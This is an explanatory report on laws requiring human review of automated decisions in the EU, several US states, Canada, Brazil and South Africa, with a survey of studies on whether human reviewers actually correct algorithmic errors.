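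Some feedback loops also pass through other companies. If the lender refuses an applicant, he may borrow elsewhere at a ruinous rate and fail to repay. The credit bureau records this, which lowers his score with the first lender. The wording of Article 15(4) might cover this, but the provider of the first lender's model could do little about the second lender's interest rates. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in the act's robustness provisions, which include Article 15, and noted that researchers had paid these provisions little attention.

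### The new dates, and guidance on oversight

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The July amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

The postponement covers Articles 6, 14, 15 and 26 but not Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule for classifying them does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain yet, and the amendment does not resolve this question.

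Many systems already in use will stay exempt for longer. If a provider releases a system before the relevant date, the act applies to its operators only once someone significantly changes its design. A lender could start using a scoring model in November 2027 and keep using it for years without meeting Article 14. Only high-risk systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030.

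This could weaken Article 15(4) in particular. Nightly retraining changes how a model scores people, but perhaps not its design. If retraining does not count as a significant change, a private lender's learning system could remain exempt from the rule on feedback loops indefinitely, even though its loops would have had the longest time to develop.

On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Businesses had until 23 July to comment, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The draft does not cover how to oversee these systems, but the amended act also provides for Commission guidelines on the requirements themselves,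 including those in Articles 14 and 26.

For now, providers can consult the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI agency. An official European standard would have more legal weight, because authorities presume that a provider who follows one complies with the requirements it covers.

### Suspending a platform worker

The AI Act allows the EU and its member states to give workers stronger protection, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, provides this for people who find work through apps. The EU institutions expect it to help more than 28 million people, according to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*.

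Under Article 10 of the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally detrimental. The rule also covers self-employed workers. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent, and it does not require the worker to show that a suspension affected them significantly, so Uber could not defend an automatic suspension by arguing that it was brief.

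The rule makes emergencies harder to handle. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver is drunk, the platform needs someone on duty to suspend his account. A large company can afford night staff, but a small one may struggle. An exception for short safety suspensions would help, though platforms might be tempted to call every fraud alert a safety matter.

People can still rubber-stamp automated decisions even when the law requires a human to decide. Platforms must therefore have enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This protection addresses the Spanish regulator's concern about reviewers who suffer for disagreeing with a system.

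Decisions about pay and who gets each trip are harder to classify. Software can still make them, unless the result is as detrimental as a suspension. A driver whose app still works but offers him no trips for a month has a good argument that this is as detrimental as being suspended.

Article 11 adds rights for workers after a decision. The platform must explain decisions that its automated systems make or support, and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If it suspends a worker, he must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. He can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. (Article 11 does not apply to people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms.)

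If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate him. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. If a driver showed that the software had mistaken a road closure for fraud, the platform would have to restore his account and take steps to stop the software from suspending other drivers on the same road, so his review could also help people who never complained.

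Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had yet to take any steps. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty about how states would implement it. Both accounts predate the deadline, so they do not show how many states met it.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a driver generally can't enforce it directly against a private platform. If his country has missed the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that law has no suitable rule, he still has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR to challenge an automatic suspension.

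## Human review in the laws of other countries

Laws outside Europe differ in how much a system must influence a decision before they apply, and in what they then require a person to do. A single hiring case can show how they differ. A man applies for an office job at a large company, and software gives his application a low score. The hiring manager sees the score in red on her dashboard. She could open his answers but doesn't, and rejects him after five seconds. European regulators would not treat her glance as meaningful involvement, so in Europe the decision would count as solely automated.

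### California's privacy regulations

From 1 January 2027, many businesses in California must follow new regulations on automated decisions under the state's Consumer Privacy Act. The regulations apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about work, housing or financial services. According to the National Law Review, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

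Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) lists three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and she must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The hiring manager may meet the first and third requirements, but she fails the second because she ignored the applicant's answers, so the regulations apply to his rejection.

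If she had read his answers for ten minutes and then agreed with the score, the rules would not apply, even if the score had swayed her. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. The agency later dropped that category, much as EU lawmakers dropped "predominantly" from Article 22.

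A business covered by the regulations must tell people beforehand that it will use the technology, explain on request how the technology works, and let them opt out. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister point out that the business will probably need another process for people who opt out. If the job applicant opts out, a person might read his application from the start. But he has to choose before he knows his score, and he may worry that the other process will be slower.

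A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. Such an appeal resembles review on request in Europe, and will probably be cheaper than the opt-out for a business with many applicants.

The applicant may not get even that. *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026) notes narrower exceptions for some hiring decisions. One applies if an employer uses the tool only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that meets these conditions must still give the applicant a notice and an explanation, but does not need to have a person read his answers.

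### Dismissals and medical claims in California

California has a separate law for existing employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

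How much this protects an employee depends on what counts as corroboration. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because he scanned too few parcels. A reviewer who checks the scanning records will find the same low count, because the recommendation was based on those records. If she asks his supervisor, she may learn that his scanner was broken for a week. SB 947 lets her do either, since she may use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information".

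The bill was stricter in June 2026, when a California Legislature committee analysis described a duty to conduct "an independent investigation". The June version also covered "deactivation", as in the Uber cases. The final rule contains neither provision, although the word "deactivation" still appears in a clause about the burden of proof.

SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", and The National Law Review (2026) expects litigation over it. An employer could say the score was only one of several factors. But once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This seems fair, because a dismissed worker is unlikely to find out how the manager used the score. The penalty is only $500 per violation, which may be less than a careful investigation costs, though public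 prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

The rejected applicant cannot use SB 947 because he was never an employee.

California goes further for medical care. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

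This rule applies however little the software influenced anybody, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that the score was a minor factor. Insurers can still use software to approve treatment, which saves clinicians' time for the decisions that could harm a patient. A doctor who rejected a claim after glancing at a red score would break the rule, because she had not considered the patient's history.

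### Colorado's lower threshold

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the replacement, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers systems that "materially influence" consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. This means the system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

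Under this test, a company cannot avoid the law just by having a person make the decision. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two "vastly different" in *A view from DC*.

It can be hard to tell whether a score affected an outcome. Two managers might both see an applicant's red score and reject him, one because of the score and the other because he lacks a qualification. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the state's October draft of the implementing rules presumed that a score had influenced the person deciding if she saw it and her decision matched it, unless the employer showed otherwise. The presumption covered a promotion tool even if the manager interviewed every candidate and reviewed their files.

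Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, urged the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. He has a point, since a manager can agree with a score without being influenced by it. But the applicant can't prove what the manager was thinking, whereas the employer can at least ask her and keep a record.

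Colorado adopted final rules on 19 November. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may count as materially influencing a decision under these rules if the person responsible reviews it, or if it narrows the information she considers. The rejected applicant is therefore probably covered whether the manager spent five seconds or ten minutes on him.

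The threshold is low, but the law excludes advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, so it would not help a teenager whose feed is full of dieting videos. It also excludes fraud prevention, and its employment rules cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. A self-employed driver suspended for suspected fraud would probably be outside the law on both grounds.

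The statute lists public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the state's view that the law does not apply to state and local governments. On that view, it would not help the woman who was refused a benefit by a public agency because of the funeral money.

### Review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

In Colorado, a rejected job applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days that describes the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can have factual errors in their data corrected, but the law exempts predictions and scores from correction. They can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

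The statute describes this review in more detail than the GDPR does. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, limitations and main factors. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". The applicant's answers and CV would be primary evidence, so looking again at the red score would not be enough. Like the EU's AI Act, the statute does not list time among the things a reviewer needs.

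The August draft of the rules added that, where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology in the review and had to finish it within 45 days. Duane Morris (2026) reports that the draft also required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. Without such a pause, a job applicant who waits 30 days for an explanation and another 45 for the review would wait at least 75 days in total, and the employer may have hired someone else by then.

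The words "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right further. Suppose an employer rejects 50,000 applicants a year and 5 per cent of them ask for a review. At ten minutes each, the 2,500 reviews would take about 417 hours. The employer might call that unreasonable, even though having a person read all 50,000 applications would have taken more than 8,300 hours. A fair test would take into account that the employer still saves about 95 per cent of that time.

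Under the adopted rules, relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must give specific evidence for its decision, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). That should prevent companies from refusing everyone with a standard letter. The staffing factor is more worrying, because an employer that has dismissed its recruiters could cite their absence as a reason to refuse every review. EDRi raised a similar objection to the proposed change to Article 22.

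### Enforcement in Colorado

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, although they can still use existing discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work in the first financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as saying it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

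A federal lawsuit restricts enforcement further. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case in April 2026. On 27 April the court issued an order, agreed by the parties, that also covers the replacement law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, so the deadline is 17 December if the period began on 19 November. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

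According to *Automated Decisions*, the order goes further and bars the attorney general from ever acting on violations that occur before those 14 days have passed. The difference matters to someone whom an employer rejects in January and then denies a review. He may only have to wait for enforcement on Moore & Van Allen's account, but on that of *Automated Decisions* the state can never punish the employer for what it did to him. The order does not strike down the law, which still takes effect on 1 January.

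### Canada: a person for the most serious decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private companies. It covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them, so a system needs little influence over a decision to be covered. The human involvement it requires depends on how serious the decision's effects could be.

A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels. These range from level I, where the effects are slight, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Software may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, humans must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

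This allows a department to automate small decisions without paying someone to approve them. But each system has a single level, even though the same decision can harm some people more than others. A benefit system might be at level II because most claimants can manage a two-week delay, but one of them could lose her home because of it. Departments also assess their own systems, and a lower level means less work for them.

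The directive doesn't cover the rejected applicant if he applied to a private company. If he applied to a federal department, it should cover him, since it has included departments' internal services since 2023. The department might assign its hiring tool to level II, reasoning that an unsuccessful applicant can apply for other jobs. No human would then have to make the decision, though the department would still have to tell him about any way to challenge it. At level III a human would have to make the final decision, but the manager could argue that she did so when she clicked "reject", because the directive doesn't specify how closely she must look before deciding.

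### Brazil: a review, but perhaps not by a person

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing. These include decisions that define someone's professional, consumer or credit profile. The article is broader than the GDPR on this point because it does not require the effect to be legal or similarly significant.

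Brazil's data-protection law does not guarantee that a person will carry out the review of an automated decision. The 2018 text did, but the government removed that guarantee before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, leaving the details to the data-protection authority. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and affect the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

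A company can therefore argue that running the application through software again counts as a review. That could help an applicant whose credit record contained someone else's debt, as long as the company corrected the record first. It would not help the woman with the funeral money, because her balance was correct. The job applicant must also first persuade the company or the authorities that the decision was solely automated despite the manager's glance.

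### South Africa: a right to make representations

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is closer to Europe's older law. It generally prohibits decisions that have legal consequences for people or substantially affect them if those decisions are based solely on automated processing intended to profile them. The exceptions cover certain decisions connected with contracts, and decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that protects people's interests. The Legal 500's *Why POPIA’s Section 71 Matters For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the protective measures must give the person enough information about the logic of the processing and let them make representations.

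Like the EU's 1995 directive, section 71 does not expressly require human intervention, although someone who makes representations presumably expects a person to consider them. The section's focus on profiles also limits which decisions it covers. A parking camera that records an overstay does not evaluate the driver, so an automatic fine would probably fall outside the section.

A score that predicts how well someone would do a job is clearly a profile. The Legal 500 gives the example of a recruiter who, much like the glancing manager, merely confirms a tool's rejections, and says it may be difficult to argue that a human meaningfully reviewed them. This is a commentator's reading, not a court's. If it is right, the applicant can complain to the Information Regulator or sue for damages, which he could not do under Colorado's new law.

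### The same rejection under each law

The table shows how each law would treat the rejected applicant. The last column shows the result if the manager had studied the application properly before agreeing with the score.

| Law | When it applies | What a person must do | Rejected after a glance | Rejected after proper study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Understand and analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the result | Covered: notice and explanation, plus an opt-out or human appeal unless a hiring exception applies | Not covered |
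| California SB 947 | Employer relies solely or primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output | Not covered, as he is not an employee | Not covered |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity | A qualified clinician decides | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | On request, review the primary evidence without defaulting to the output, if commercially reasonable | Covered: explanation, correction of data and possible review, with enforcement restricted for now | Probably covered, with the same rights |
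| Canada's directive | Federal system makes or assists an administrative decision | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Private employer: not covered. Federal department: covered, but a glance may be enough | Private employer: not covered. Federal department: covered, and the human-decision rule is met |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision affects someone's interests | Nothing specified | Arguably covered: review on request, possibly by software | Not covered |
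| South Africa, section 71 | Solely automated profiling has legal or substantial effects | Nothing expressly specified | Probably covered: prohibited unless an exception applies, with a right to make representations | Not covered |

The last two columns also show what each law encourages employers to do. In California, an employer can avoid the privacy regulations on automated decisions by having managers read applications properly, which may help applicants more than a right to appeal. The danger is humanwashing, where managers only appear to review the applications. In Colorado, the employer must give the same notices whether or not managers read applications carefully, so the law gives it less reason to pay for careful reading before a rejection. But an applicant there can ask for reconsideration even if the first manager read the file and made a mistake, a right that Article 22 of the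 GDPR would not provide.

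## Whether human reviewers correct automated errors

The loan officer who overlooked a payslip was meaningfully involved in her decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to it. But such involvement does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. As in Huq's objection to human review, that depends on whether officers correct more errors than they introduce.

Where a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as lending and refusing, whether review reduces errors depends on three rates. If the software errs in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers overturn a share *q* of its wrong outputs and a share *r* of its right ones, review reduces errors only when *eq* exceeds (1 − *e*)*r*. For example, if *e* is 10 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, reviewers of 1,000 cases correct 50 of the 100 errors. If *r* is 5 per cent, they also overturn 45 of the 900 right decisions, for a net reduction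 of 5 errors. If *r* is 6 per cent, they overturn 54, which leaves 4 more errors than without review.

The condition means that more than half of all overrides must be correct. An organisation can't tell from its override rate whether it meets this standard. The reviewers who save 5 decisions override 95 outputs, and those who lose 4 override a similar number, 104. The rate does limit how many errors reviewers can correct, since those who override only 20 outputs can correct at most 20 errors.

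In this arithmetic, all mistakes count equally. If a benefits agency thinks that wrongly refusing a claim does three times as much harm as wrongly paying one, an official who checks only refusals reduces total harm as long as more than a quarter of her overrides are right.

It also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that nobody can judge whether a decision was biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, it isn't even clear whether an employer's overseer must accept the software provider's idea of fairness. Most experiments avoid this difficulty by using tasks with known answers, so they are a better guide to cases like the missed payslips than to that of the woman with the funeral money, whose refusal was correct under the rule.

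### When people know more than the software

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a loan officer decides after seeing a score.

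People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The first comparison matters to an employer deciding whether to give staff a new tool. For a law that adds a human reviewer to software, the relevant comparison is with the software alone, and that result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Adding people lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better, while the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better.

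In one of the experiments, the software was 73 per cent accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake reviews alone and 69 per cent with the software. They were 81 per cent accurate at identifying birds alone and 90 per cent with the software. Compared with using the software alone, involving people therefore produced 40 fewer right answers per 1,000 hotel reviews and 170 more per 1,000 birds, although *e* was 27 per cent for both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the software.

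This is a problem for human review, since organisations often buy software because it does the job better than their staff. But the results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real office work. For example, a loan officer who can phone the applicant's employer has an advantage over someone who has only the data given to the software.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint from October, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only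 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some mistakes.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a large language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model could apparently have done much better by relying on it more, though real patients' cases are less tidy than written ones.

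### When the advice is wrong

Reviewers are there to catch the software's errors, but averages over whole tasks do not show how they perform in those cases. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

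The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The last column applies their averages to the 40 mammograms. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70 per cent of them.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
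| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. Automation bias was only part of the problem, since all three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct ones. On these figures, the first two groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion, even though 30 per cent were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice.

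In a pilot study published in July 2026, 10 readers interpreted mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. In those cases, readers caught 71 per cent of cancers unaided but only 39 per cent with the tool, and eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely at the images when using it. Where the tool raised a false alarm, however, readers cleared 39 per cent of the healthy women with the tool, compared with 21 per cent unaided.

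If this is typical, reviewers are better at rejecting a false alarm, which gives them a place to look, than at noticing something the software left out. But false alarms can mislead inexperienced reviewers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test of nine readers on 20 brain scans. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

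Wrong advice can also lead people to make worse decisions than they would with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without any. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which a language model's wrong answers swayed doctors' diagnoses.

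*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors anyway. The comparison doesn't establish how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors would have caught.

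### Biased advice about loans and jobs

Outside medicine, the most relevant experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people do sums against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to pay back. They then trained software to predict who would do well. One version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The other, which they called fair, ignored both.

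Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if the person they picked had performed well. Some saw grades from the fair version of the software, some saw grades from the discriminatory version, and the rest had no software. The researchers told everyone who saw the discriminatory version's grades that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

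Despite the warning, professionals using the discriminatory version were as likely to follow its advice as those using the fair version. Without software, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair version removed the preference for women but not for Germans. With the discriminatory version, the professionals chose against women and Italians.

Automation bias is an unlikely explanation for this, because the professionals mostly ignored the software. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either version of the software. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice even when it is good. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on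 discrimination*, which announced the results in January 2025, omits this conclusion.

The two findings are compatible. Each professional rejected much of the advice, but the group with the discriminatory version made about 5,700 choices in total, so a slight push in the same direction each time could change which applicants won overall. These reviewers' decisions therefore took on the software's bias and lost much of the benefit of its predictions.

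The setting was artificial, and the participants could not interview applicants. But the researchers also spoke to 13 of the professionals, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch discrimination probably has to tell them to do so even when it costs the bank money.

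### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Two older studies of real decisions suggest that the value of human review depends a good deal on who the reviewer is and what she knows. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who saw risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Most of the judges who overrode the recommendations did worse than the algorithm would have. A minority did better, and the researchers found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked.

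*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides the best-known evidence in favour of reviewers. It examines call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score, and screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Unlike the participants in most experiments, they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine also counts child-welfare staff among the people who have corrected bad algorithmic advice.

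The screeners' *q* was higher than their *r*, which is necessary but not sufficient for review to improve accuracy. If the software errs in 10 per cent of cases, *q* must be more than nine times as high as *r*, because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one. The screeners clearly noticed some of the errors, but it is harder to know how many good recommendations they also rejected, because nobody can be sure what would have happened to a child if they had decided differently.

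### Time, targets and permission to disagree

Reviewers in experiments usually have time to look at each case and can disagree with the system without a manager objecting. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, collected examples of reviewers working in worse conditions.

Poland's employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different amounts of help. Advisers could change a jobseeker's group, but they had too much work, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when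 the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers had set targets for volume.

Private companies can have the same problem. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were signing off denials in batches without opening the patients' files, an account that Cigna disputed. Even a well-qualified doctor who works that way has a *q* close to zero.

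Override rates in public systems are harder to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. They may have been deferring to the software, or it may usually have been right. Either way, if VioGén was wrong in more than 5 per cent of cases, the officers could not have corrected all of its errors.

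The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84 per cent of British organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs. Two-thirds reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. But many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment review believed that people were making their decisions, while managers were rejecting red-scored candidates at a glance.

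### Ben Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these rules expect of them, so the rules make bad software easier to defend without protecting the public from it. An agency can buy a tool that nobody would trust by itself, promise that staff will catch its mistakes, and blame the staff when they don't. Green would instead make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

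The EDPS largely agrees, and warns that relying on people as the last safeguard risks "legitimizing defective and controversial systems". It recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses such a system. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or unsuitable treatments in some cases. The suppliers assumed that cancer doctors would notice these errors, but many of the doctors had neither the time nor the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

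A supporter of human review could reply that Green's premise is too general, since people improved on the software at identifying birds, and so did some of the judges. These results support testing reviewers, which Green also wants, but they don't justify a law that requires review everywhere without finding out where it helps.

A better reply to Green is that a government may keep using the software after it abolishes the reviewer. Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud with or without human review, and its findings were wrong much less often when someone had reviewed the case. If a government is going to use a flawed system anyway, the people it accuses may well prefer an imperfect reviewer to none. Green could answer that a reviewer should not lend legitimacy to a fraud finding that has a 44 per cent chance of being wrong. Which argument is right depends on whether the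 agency would have dropped the system if it could not point to a reviewer, and that is hard to know in advance.

Review by institutions can also be a token gesture. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

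Green's argument is weakest against review on request. The woman with the funeral money wants an official who can listen to her and use whatever discretion the law allows, not one who will vouch for the software.

### Which measures help

In 2026, the EDPS followed its report with a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The report and the checklist recommend many ways to make reviewers more effective but give almost no results from testing these measures. There is often good evidence that a problem exists but little evidence that the proposed remedy solves it.

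An officer could record her own decision before she sees the score, which the EDPS suggests for tasks that aren't urgent. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and could revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. An officer who decides first can therefore still defer to the score afterwards, but there is a record of what she originally thought. She also has to do the whole job herself, which removes most of the time saved by automation.

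**Workload limits.** The checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift but doesn't suggest a number of cases. It also recommends no other tasks during review, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The study was small and covered what people thought of the work, not which approach catches the most errors.

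**Planted errors.** Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends a similar practice for automated decisions, provided that it doesn't affect real people. Planting errors keeps reviewers alert and gives an estimate of *q*, the share of errors they catch. If an officer finds 20 of 40 planted errors, her true rate is probably between about 35 and 65 per cent, assuming the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

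But an officer who overturned everything would find all 40, so the organisation must also measure how often a reviewer overturns files known to be right. This takes far more work, because estimating an *r* of 5 or 6 per cent to within one percentage point requires about 2,000 such files. Few organisations could do this for each reviewer, though a large one could do it for a whole team.

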